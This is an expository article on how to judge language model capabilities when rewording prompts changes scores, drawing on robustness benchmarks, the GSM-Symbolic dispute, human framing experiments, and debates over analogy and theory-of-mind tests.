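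The weakest claim, that a model can do something at least sometimes, needs the condition "above the level of guessing". Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and prints random tokens. It has a tiny chance of printing any correct answer, so if any possible success were enough, the program would count as able to do everything. Even with this condition, the claim is easy to support with one good prompt and hard to refute, because a better prompt may exist that nobody has tried.

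By contrast, one real failure refutes the strongest claim, and no number of successes quite proves it. Evaluators can still put an upper limit on the failure rate with the rule that Wang and colleagues apply to failed attempts. If 300 independent prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/300, or 1%. To support a claim of 99.9% success, an evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure. The prompts must be a fair sample of what users write, since an evaluator would learn very little about other phrasings from 3,000 runs of one template.

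How often a model should have to succeed before we say it can do something depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin point out that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model shows the capability in any situation.

A published claim should therefore include the success rate instead of just the word "can". For example, the Maryland study's SimpleQA results could support the claim that GPT-4.1 "can answer 49% of these questions", but only if "can" means getting a question right under at least one wording. A fuller claim would include that definition and add that GPT-4.1 answered 37% correctly on average across paraphrases and 25% correctly under every paraphrase. It would also include the number of paraphrases, whether the evaluator reran each one, and the model's tools and settings.

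Negative claims need the same care. "The model cannot do this" should usually read "the model did not do this in 640 attempts (20 wordings, 32 runs each)", so that readers can judge how thoroughly the evaluators tested it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test conditions. Under that definition, a single failed item still needs a diagnosis, because unclear wording or a fault in the scoring code may have caused it.

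### Which part of the dispute is verbal

Two researchers who have the full table of Model C's marks, and expect the same marks on future tests, may still argue about whether it "has the capability". They are arguing about what the phrase means, and could end the argument by saying instead that the model "succeeds under four of the five wordings". Van Duijn and colleagues similarly describe the debate over whether language models understand text as partly a dispute about words.

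Wang and colleagues joined a debate that is similar in places, about whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, gives it new capabilities or brings out old ones. In their example, a model completes each step of a five-step problem 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). After training, it completes each step 70% of the time and solves 17% of such problems (0.7^5). Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because the success rate crossed their thresholds, but someone who thinks the model had the ability all along could accept the same numbers.

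Other disagreements are about what will happen next, and agreeing on what words mean won't settle them. If Model B has a skill and slips at random, it should get about 80% of items right under a sixth wording, and its mistakes should be unpredictable from the phrasing. If it succeeds by matching familiar phrases, it should fail more often as the phrasing gets less familiar. Similarly, Kevin's perfect record with vases he remembers would not show how well he does with new ones.

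What happens inside the model when a wording fails is also a factual question. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments on a small model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model predicted moves legal on the new board, so it was using the information.

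An evaluator could try something similar on Model C's fifth wording. If the correct answer were present in the model's activity, and strengthening it produced a correct reply, the evaluator would have good reason to say that the wording had blocked a competence the model had. If the evaluator could not find the answer there, that explanation would lose much of its support. Van Duijn and colleagues consider such evidence scarce, partly because researchers need access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Most such work therefore covers small models and narrow tasks.

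## Whether the variation behaves like random error

Whether Model B's mistakes under a sixth wording would be random is a question that evidence can answer. There are three possibilities:

- **Chance.** The model would answer the same prompt differently on another run, and the wording has nothing to do with it.
- **A fixed quirk.** A wording fails on the same items every time, but nothing in its text shows in advance which items those will be.
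- **A systematic weakness.** The failures follow from some feature of the wording, such as typing errors or unfamiliar phrasing. An evaluator who knows the feature can say when the model will fail.

Four tests help to separate them:

| Test | Chance | Fixed quirk | Systematic weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does rewording change more answers than rerunning does? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does a wording's effect come back on another run? | No | Yes | Yes |
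| Does the original wording do better than its rewordings? | No | No | Yes, if the model has memorised it |
| Do features of the wording predict the failures? | No | No | Yes |

### Brittlebench's variance split

Romanou and colleagues made the broadest recent measurement. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks by adding misspellings and stray spaces, placing characters around the prompt, adding text such as a persona, and paraphrasing. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six Llama and Qwen models.

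Each answer earns a mark of 1 or 0, and the team split the variance of these marks into two parts:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

Variance between items is high when a model always gets some items right and others wrong, while variance within items is high when the model's marks on the same item change with the wording. The model's brittleness score is the within-item variance as a share of the total variance.

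The three invented models all average 80%, so the total variance of their marks is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The table adds, as Model D, the model from the first section that ignores the wording and is right 80% of the time at random:

| Model | Variance between items | Variance within items | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0 | 0.16 | 100% |
| C | 0 | 0.16 | 100% |
| D (expected values) | 0.032 | 0.128 | 80% |

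Models B and C get the same score because both average 0.8 on every item, so the split cannot distinguish Model C's wording effect from Model B's item-by-wording interaction.

Model D scores 80% even though the wording has no effect on it, because with only one run of each prompt, the formula counts every chance difference between two answers as an effect of the wording. Romanou and colleagues also used one run per prompt, so they describe their wording share as an upper bound. Running Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero reduced the problem for that model.

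With that limit, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. By benchmark, it accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between items dominated on the other four. When students graded replies for Hua and colleagues, their marks were also least stable on GPQA. Both results may partly reflect guessing, because a model that doesn't know the answer to a hard question may pick a different option each time the text changes.

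The score also depends on which changes an evaluator includes. Romanou and colleagues point out that a harsher set of changes would automatically raise it, so evaluators can use it to compare models tested on the same changes, but it is not a fixed property of a model.

### Why 2.7% and one half can both be right

Messing's 2.7% for wording on MMLU is a share of the variance in an average score, while the half that Romanou and colleagues found is a share of the variance in single answers.

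Suppose the variance of single answers is 0.16, with half of it (0.08) between items and half from the item-by-wording interaction. By the division rules in Messing's model, averaging shrinks the second half more:

| What the evaluator reports | Variance from items | Variance from wording | Wording's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.08 | 0.08 | 50% |
| Average over 200 items and 4 wordings | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 20% |
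| The same, averaged over 3 models | 0.0004 | 0.00003 | 8% |

The last row assumes that the three models do badly on the same items but on different wordings. It matches the size of Messing's design, so averaging alone could explain most of the gap between the two figures. His repeated runs also reduced chance variation, and none of his wordings contained misspellings.

### Changes in the ranking of models

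Romanou and colleagues found that a single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A case counts even if only two adjacent models swap places, and some of the models have similar scores. The three Qwen models averaged 81.5%, 78.5% and 75.7% on the original questions, so a shift of three points can reverse the order of two of them.

The rank correlation measures how much the order of the models changed. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.94. When the prompts contained no worked examples, it averaged 0.91 after the team added spaces around punctuation, but 0.67 after they put quotation marks around the prompt and 0.63 after they added line breaks. The last two are large changes. However, the team did not rerun the original prompts, so it is unclear how often the order would have changed by chance.

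*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found more stable rankings across 34 models. The rankings on original and paraphrased questions had a Kendall's tau (another measure of agreement that equals 1 for identical rankings) above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. The models' accuracy ranged from about 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%. Reordering models that far apart takes much larger score changes than reordering models with similar accuracy.

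### Rewording compared with rerunning

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and colleagues ran each prompt often enough to separate the effect of wording from chance. They asked 12 models for unusual uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and they also counted the ideas in each reply.

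| Source of variation | Share for originality | Share for number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Prompts that suit some models better (for ideas, the remainder) | 12.1% | 10.8% |

The choice of prompt affected originality over three times as much as chance did, but it affected the number of ideas far less than chance did. Most of the prompts that raised originality asked for more than the baseline did. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. Four other prompts made only minor changes to the baseline: a rewording, a formatting rule, a different order of information and some typing errors. Originality under these four was about the same as under the baseline, so rewording alone seems to have added little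 to chance variation.

The experiment could not have detected a pattern like Model B's, because it tested only one item, the bottle. A wording that helps with bottles and hurts with bricks would have looked harmless. The formatting rule, which banned titles and colons, also led the models to produce fewer ideas and repeat the same phrasing more often.

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, found the opposite: results barely varied between runs, but the differences between two prompts were sometimes large. She gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on 127 genes and asked each for the 20 most likely to show a true difference between two kinds of tissue. She ran each prompt ten times at temperature zero. She reports the agreement between runs for the ranking task, in which each model gave the same list every time. The lists from the two versions of the prompt shared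 17 of 20 genes for GPT-5.2, three for Gemini 3 and all 20 for Claude Opus 4.5.

The two prompts that Riasat calls semantically equivalent give different instructions. One asks the model to weigh both the size of the difference and the statistical evidence for it. The other says to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. Two careful statisticians, each following one of the prompts, would produce different lists, so Gemini 3 may have followed its instructions correctly. Riasat acknowledges that the prompts may change the criteria the model is told to use.

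Claude's perfect agreement between the two prompts does not show skill either. In a separate ranking task, Claude named 20 genes per run that were not in the table.

Testing whether the variation behaves like random error on ordinary benchmark questions would require checked paraphrases and repeated runs of each one. The Maryland study used checked paraphrases but ran each only once, while Haase and colleagues did repeated runs but on only one item.

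### Whether a wording's effect comes back

The identical lists from Riasat's ten runs fit the earlier point that, at temperature zero, a wording that fails once will usually fail again.

Romanou and colleagues ran the open models both with and without worked examples in the prompt, which allows a rougher check on whole-test wording effects. If the effect of a change were due to chance, its size in one set-up would not help predict its size in the other.

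| Change | Model | Loss without examples (points) | Loss with examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five quotation marks at each end of the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 22.5 |
| The same | Qwen 3 8B | 16.5 | 27.3 |
| The same | Llama 3.1 70B | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| A persona | Llama 3.1 8B | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| A persona | Llama 3.1 70B | 5.3 | 14.7 |
| A persona | Qwen 3 32B | 0.4 | −2.5 (a gain) |
| Five line breaks at each end | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 20.3 |

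The large losses recurred in the second set-up, so chance was not their main cause. Small effects were less consistent. The persona barely lowered Qwen 3 32B's score in one set-up and raised it in the other, and the line breaks barely lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score unless the prompt also contained examples.

An effect that recurs on one model may be absent from another. The quotation marks lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 1.9 points and GPT-5's by only 0.8. Haase and colleagues saw similar differences in originality, which they averaged over 100 runs, leaving little room for chance. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the 12 models under the "most creative person" prompt and fell as low as eleventh under others, while Gemini 3 Pro came first or second under every prompt. An evaluator therefore can't measure a wording's effect on one model and subtract it from the other models' scores.

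### Whether the original wording does better

If the published wording of a question is one of many equally good ones, models should score higher on it than on its paraphrases about as often as they score lower. Models should do better on the published wording if they saw the question during training or if developers tuned them to the benchmark's style.

Several studies find that models tend to score higher on a benchmark's original questions than on reworded ones. *On Robustness and Reliability* drew one wording at random for each question, 1,000 times per benchmark, and compared the resulting scores with the score on the original questions. On MMLU, the original score was above the middle half of the random scores for 28 of the 34 models, inside it for five and below it for one. If the original wording were an ordinary random draw, its score should have been above the middle half for only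 eight or nine models.

That count is good evidence of the effect's direction but weak evidence of its size. Each random score averages over thousands of questions, so the random scores differ very little, and even a tiny advantage puts the original above them. The models also answered the same paraphrases, so one faulty batch would lower nearly every model's score.

The paraphrasing model was instructed to complete any sentence fragment in a natural way, which gives some reason to suspect such faults. In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the model being tested picks which of four endings best continues a passage, so the correct ending may no longer fit once the passage has been completed. The team plans to have people check the paraphrases.

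Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 600 school science questions. When each model answered questions paraphrased by the other, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on the easier set and from 89% to 83% on the harder one, while Mistral's fell from 84% to 74% and from 75% to 69%. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Navarro Carranza did not check whether the questions were in the models' training data, and found by hand that some paraphrases had added or dropped information.

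Other results show no consistent advantage for the original wording. When the prompts contained no worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 1.8 and 3.2 points higher on the three kinds of paraphrase in Brittlebench than on the original questions. Llama 3.1 70B gained about two points, Claude Opus 4.5 stayed within 0.4 points of its original score, and GPT-5 lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made some questions easier by standardising their language.

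As with the Maryland team's GSM8K results, a net drop could come from memorisation or from faulty paraphrases. The benchmark's age can help tell them apart, since older questions have had more time to enter training data. *On Robustness and Reliability* reports that more models tended to do better on the original wording when the benchmark was older. However, the correlation across only six benchmarks was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant, and the paper presents overfitting as a conjecture.

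### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

The best-known argument about this kind of drop concerns changed numbers as well as changed words. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates whose details could vary, such as the quantities in a problem about 31 building blocks and 8 stuffed animals. They generated 50 versions of each, giving 50 parallel tests of 100 questions. New numbers change the correct answer, so this is not strictly rewording, but the steps needed to solve the problem stay the same.

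GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models on different versions of the GSM8K math questions and found that a model's score varied from one version to another. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was more than one standard deviation above the model's average across versions. The paper suggested that the original questions might have leaked into training data, and it concluded that language models do not perform formal reasoning.

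In November 2024, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov re-analysed the results in their ICLR Blogposts article, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They argued that scores should vary between versions even if the model's reasoning never changes, because models make arithmetic mistakes. If a model gets each question right with a fixed probability p, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is √(p(1 − p)/100).

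For Llama 3 8B, which scored 74% on the original questions, random error would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. The highest and lowest of 50 such scores would typically be about 20 points apart, but the actual scores ranged only from about 69% to 81%. Ivanova and colleagues attribute this smaller spread to templates that vary in difficulty, since a problem that a model almost always solves adds little variation. On this evidence, the spread between versions gives no reason to doubt the models' reasoning.

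The drop from the original questions needs a different explanation, and they proposed larger numbers. In the template printed as an example in the paper, the total number of toys could be anything from 100 to 500, while the original problem had 62. The template could not have generated the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models made mistakes in additions of different lengths, then estimated each model's chance of getting all three steps of the problem right:

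| Model | With the paper's number ranges | With ranges closer to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.2% | 99.0% |

Larger numbers would explain about 4.5 of the 5.9 points that Phi-3.5-mini lost between the original questions and the new versions, but less than one point for Llama 3 8B. The estimate covers only one of the 100 templates, so it shows that the new questions could have been harder but not that they were harder in general.

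For a similar reason, the drop in 21 of the 25 models is weaker evidence than it looks. All 25 answered the same 100 original questions, so if those questions happened to have easy numbers, nearly every model would show a drop. Leaked questions would have the same effect, and Ivanova and colleagues accept that both explanations could be true.

A later test returned to another variant, in which researchers added to each problem a statement meant to be irrelevant. The original models had done much worse on these problems. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on whether the frontier models of 2026 still fail, reports that the drop shrinks drastically once problems in which the added statement might matter are removed. For example, if a problem mentions that three of the apples in a basket are rotten and then asks how many a shopkeeper can sell, subtracting three is sensible. Much of the drop was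 therefore caused by unclear questions, which are a fault in the test.

### Predicting failures from the wording

The type of change predicts a good deal about the loss. These are the average losses that Romanou and colleagues measured across their six benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 |
| Typing errors | 4.28 | 9.32 |
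| Missing common words, such as "the" | 4.56 | 8.34 |
| Worst of three additions, such as a persona | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Worst of three kinds of padding around the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Worst of three kinds of paraphrase | 0.38 | 5.66 |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points to damaged text at worst, but only 0.38 to paraphrases. GPT-5 lost 9.32 points to damaged text and 5.66 to paraphrases. Random losses would not depend on the type of change in this way. However, GPT-5's loss from paraphrases could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 12.4 points, depending on which benchmarks the team included, while Claude's was at most 1.5.

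By default, these tests gave each word a 50% chance of a typing error. The setting for extra spaces gave each character a 10% chance of being followed by up to ten spaces, which would put about 30 gaps into a 300-character question. Few people write like that, so these figures show how models handle badly damaged text rather than ordinary typos.

Some of the loss may also come from scoring. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 with the three most harmful kinds of damage, the team excluded questions where their code could not find an answer in the reply. The average loss was 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 for the same three kinds of damage in the main results. The two analyses also weight the benchmarks differently, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from scoring. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the loss only slightly, to 2.4 points.

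The amount of change to a prompt matters as well as the type. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B fell fairly steadily as the team added more typing errors. Adding more spaces or line breaks usually did little, while adding more quotation marks caused sharper drops. On Qwen 3 8B, two changes together usually did more harm than one, with a loss of up to about 45% on MMLU. If the two effects were independent and random in direction, they would often partly cancel, but they rarely did.

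When the team split words in the prompts for coding tests, the models copied the broken words into their programs, for instance writing "numbe r" instead of "number". The programs would not run, though their logic was often intact. Under such changes, Qwen 3 32B's score on a set of programming tasks fell from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 47.6% to 1.8%. An evaluator who knew that models copy split words could predict nearly all of these failures before running the test.

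Features of the wording predict the change in score less well when the model is unknown. Padding around the prompt cut Qwen 3 32B's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.0% to 20.5%, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 4.5 points. Adding a persona or similar text raised Llama's score on the same problems by 11.8 points and lowered Qwen's by 11.3. For paraphrases, which change the prompt only mildly, nobody has yet shown that any feature of the text predicts which questions a strong model will miss.

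### An experiment that would settle the question

An evaluator could run all four tests on one dataset. The dataset would need 500 items, half from an old public benchmark and half written after the models' training ended. Each item would have ten wordings, including the original, and people would check that all ten mean the same thing. Each model would answer every wording ten times, giving 50,000 replies per model. A judge model would mark the replies, and people would check a sample of its marks.

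1. **Chance.** For each item, the evaluator calculates the success rate under each wording and the variance between those rates. Some of that variance comes from having only ten runs. For a success rate p, this part is about p(1 − p)/9, and the evaluator subtracts its average over the ten wordings. For Model D, nothing would remain on average.
2. **Recurrence.** The evaluator splits the ten runs into two halves and checks whether the wordings that did badly on an item in one half also did badly in the other. Chance would produce no correlation between the halves.
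3. **Direction.** The evaluator compares the first wording with the other nine, separately for old and new items. If the first wording does better only on the old items, memorisation is the likely cause. If it does better on both, the paraphrases are probably harder or less clear.
4. **Prediction.** Before seeing any results, the evaluator lists features that might matter, such as length, spelling and how improbable the model finds the prompt. A formula fitted to half of the items then has to predict the failures on the other half, including failures under kinds of rewording that it has not met.

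If no wording effect remains after the first step, the answers changed by chance, and rerunning the benchmark gives the right margin of error for that model. If the effects recur but no feature predicts them, an average over wordings is a sound estimate of accuracy for a group of users, and the all-wordings accuracy shows how many items any single user can count on the model to get right. If the features predict the failures, the evaluator should report accuracy separately for prompts with and without them, because a single average would hide a weakness that users could avoid and developers could fix.

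## Comparing models with people

Many evaluators would doubt that a model could do a task if rewording the question changed its score by 50 points. Psychologists have found effects that large in people. Whether such an effect is evidence that a model lacks an ability therefore depends partly on whether we would draw the same conclusion about a person.

### How much wording changes people's answers

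In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Some read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Others read that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Both versions described the same choice, but most of those who read about lives saved chose the certain outcome, while most of those who read about deaths chose the gamble.

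Survey researchers have known about such effects for longer. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that more Americans would "not allow" public speeches against democracy than would "forbid" them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated his experiment in the 1970s and again found a gap, of around 20 points. They also found an effect of question order, with Americans more willing to admit reporters from communist countries if they had just said whether those countries should admit American reporters.

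People's reasoning also depends on what an argument is about. The premises "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive" do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Many people accept the argument anyway because the conclusion is true. Jonathan Evans and colleagues measured this effect in 1983.

| Experiment | What people did | One version | Other version |
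|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Chose the certain outcome | 72% (lives saved) | 22% (deaths) |
| Rugg | Opposed the speeches | 62% ("not allow") | 46% ("forbid") |
| Schuman and Presser, 1980 survey | Would admit communist reporters | 75% (after the question about American reporters) | 55% (asked first) |
| Evans and colleagues | Accepted an invalid argument | 71% (believable conclusion) | 10% (unbelievable conclusion) |

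Only the experiments by Tversky and Kahneman and by Rugg come close to rewording in the strict sense. Schuman and Presser changed the context, and Evans and colleagues changed the content while keeping the logical form.

Researchers have interpreted these results in ways that resemble the dispute about models. Survey researchers often treat question effects as a source of error. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman used the name "invariance" for the rule their students had broken, that two descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. The robustness view holds models to the same rule. Nobody concluded that people cannot make choices, but many psychologists concluded from experiments like that of Evans and colleagues that people's grasp of logic is weaker than their success with sensible-sounding arguments suggests. Judging models as we judge people would therefore not excuse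 every failure.

Questions about opinions and gambles have no correct answer, unlike most benchmark questions. Experiments with such questions show that people are sensitive to wording, but they don't measure how often rewording an arithmetic problem about the price of fruit would change a person's answer.

### The argument for equal treatment

Psychologists who test people allow for both undeserved failures and undeserved successes. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers who test language models usually worry only about undeserved successes. They call treating every failure as a missing ability "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks obstacles that are not part of the ability.

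The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers should put similar limits on people and machines before comparing them, for example by giving both the same list of answers to choose from.

Andrew Lampinen's 2023 study shows how much prompting can affect comparisons between models and people. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had tested whether people and models could match verbs to their subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, and people did better. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

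Millière and Rathkopf describe two other obstacles. A model that must answer immediately may fail a problem that it solves when it can write out its reasoning, much as a student may need pen and paper. One process inside a model can also interfere with another. In small networks that learned a form of addition, researchers found that memorised answers still caused mistakes even though a general method was already present.

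They also warn against assuming that a model lacks an ability because its method differs from people's. A model that adds numbers by an unusual but general procedure can still add, unlike one that looks up answers in a huge table and would fail on any sum missing from it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner warned in 2021 against the similar mistake of comparing models with an idealised person who never takes shortcuts.

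### Why the kind of mistake matters

Even so, two test-takers with the same score may fail in very different ways. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In one of its riddles, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it.

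They made 30 such pairs and put them to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

Models and people had almost the same overall scores, but the models did much better on genuine riddles and the people did much better on altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles relied on a trick that was not in the riddle. When models had memorised a genuine riddle, they were more likely to solve it and less likely to solve its altered version.

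The comparison was not entirely fair to either side. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles they had memorised. That helped the models on the genuine riddles and probably hurt them on the altered ones. People had unlimited time and a sheet of paper, while the models ran without extended reasoning and had to give an answer with a one-sentence explanation. The pattern was much weaker in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 91% overall. Millière and Rathkopf could call the failures interference, in which a memorised answer blocks reasoning the model can do, but a user who asks about the cowboy would still get the wrong answer.

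The harm mistakes do also depends on what kind they are. Colleagues and managers know roughly which mistakes people make and can check for them. Different people also tend to make mistakes in different places. Suppose 1,000 offices each employ a clerk who misreads 5% of forms. An awkwardly worded form will confuse some clerks but seldom all. If every office instead uses the same model at temperature zero, also with a 5% error rate, nearly all of them will misread that form or nearly none will.

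### The dispute over analogies

The longest argument about how to compare people and models concerns letter puzzles. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave letter puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 students. They also used number grids, word pairs and short stories. GPT-3 matched or beat the students on several kinds of problem, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

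Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might have been repeating familiar material. When they shuffled the alphabet in the letter puzzles and made some steps two letters long instead of one, GPT-3 did much worse. They gave the puzzles to people mainly to check that the puzzles made sense.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test on people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the letter puzzles, they recruited 263 people online. Each puzzle came with an alphabet, which was either the normal one, one with 2 to 20 letters out of place, or a row of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with unfamiliar ones,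 especially symbols. On the hardest puzzles, people averaged 26% and the models between 8% and 20%.

In the number grids, the solver works out the pattern in three rows of three cells and fills in the empty cell, which was always at the bottom right in the original test. Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell in one variant and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

| | Original grids | Missing cell moved | Symbols instead of digits |
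|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Moving the missing cell lowered each model's score by about 33 points, although both had scored higher than people on the original grids. Replacing every digit with a symbol barely affected their scores. An evaluator who had tried only the symbols would have concluded that the models were as robust as people.

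The story test comes closest to ordinary rewording. GPT-4 and 245 people read a story and chose which of two others had the same causal structure. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the correct story often resembled the first one sentence by sentence, so they rewrote it to remove the resemblance. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. GPT-4 gave only 36 answers in each condition, so its drop is five answers and could be chance. People gave 720 answers in each condition, so the effect on them is better established. On the original problems, GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 of 18 when it came second, while people scored 78% either way.

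In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued that the difficulty was counting. To solve a puzzle with a shuffled alphabet, a model has to work out each letter's position in a list, which they said language models do badly. They gave shuffled-alphabet puzzles to 196 people and to two versions of GPT-4, one of which could write and run code. That version used code to find the letters' positions and did about as well as people. Its mistakes also looked more like people's, since 46% of them applied a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

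Lewis and Mitchell answered that nobody needs to know that "b" is the sixth letter to see which letter follows it. The puzzles' inventors also designed them to avoid arithmetic, so counting positions defeats their purpose. Millière and Rathkopf partly defend the counting explanation. People also have to keep track of steps along the alphabet, but they can glance back at it, so the task may be easier for them.

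Difficulty counting letters probably explains some of the loss. When the puzzles involved two-letter steps, the version with code failed 9 of 10 problems of one type, and in those cases it had not used code to measure the step. But the version with code also usually reasoned at length before answering, which might have helped by itself, while the plain version of GPT-4 had to give only an answer. GPT-4 could also name the next letter in Lewis and Mitchell's shuffled alphabets every time, and counting letters cannot explain the loss on grids whose missing cell had moved.

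All these models have since been replaced by newer ones. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a later study in which Claude 3 matched people on analogies involving the meanings of words, while GPT-4 and a large Llama model did worse. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length scored between 83% and 91% on analogy questions. Neither result comes from rerunning the altered puzzles, so neither shows whether the newer models would cope with a shuffled alphabet or a moved cell.

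### The dispute over theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, know or want. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one story, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sam expects chocolate.

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, wrote 40 false-belief tasks for language models. In the version he published in 2024, each task had eight scenarios, including some in which the character's belief was true. A model had to get all eight right to pass, so the scoring was strict in the same way as all-wordings accuracy. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-old children.

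In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman changed details of the stories after Kosinski had announced his first results. When he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. Ullman took the robustness view of this one ability, arguing that a few clear failures should outweigh a high average when researchers test for an understanding of other minds.

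Unlike rewording, making the bag transparent, as Ullman did, changes the correct answer. A model that still gives the original answer looks consistent but is wrong. Alterations like Ullman's and those in the riddles test whether a model responds to a change that affects the correct answer, which rewording cannot do.

Later studies added human participants and tried to explain the errors. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 did as well as people on false-belief stories and better on irony, but warns that GPT-4 had probably seen those tests in training. According to the review, models make many of the errors on Ullman's stories because they miss a practical implication, and they often answer correctly when the text states it, for instance that Sam can see what is in the bag. On the fairness argument, the models could track beliefs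 but failed to infer that Sam could see through the plastic. Defenders of Ullman's view can reply that working out what someone can see is a large part of working out what they believe.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether newer models and people can plan actions that lead others to hold particular beliefs, and found no simple ranking between them. The differences it reports for its false-belief tasks imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between people and Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance. These tasks are harder than reading about a bag, and the results don't show whether small alterations still mislead the models.

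Van Duijn and colleagues describe work on two small models that read false-belief stories. Researchers could use the models' internal activity to identify both what the character believed and what the reader knew. Changing that activity changed the models' answers, including on kinds of task the researchers had not used to find the activity. This suggests that those two models, at least, do more than match phrases to produce their answers. Van Duijn and colleagues nevertheless call leading models' performance on such tests brittle.

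### Human and model annotators

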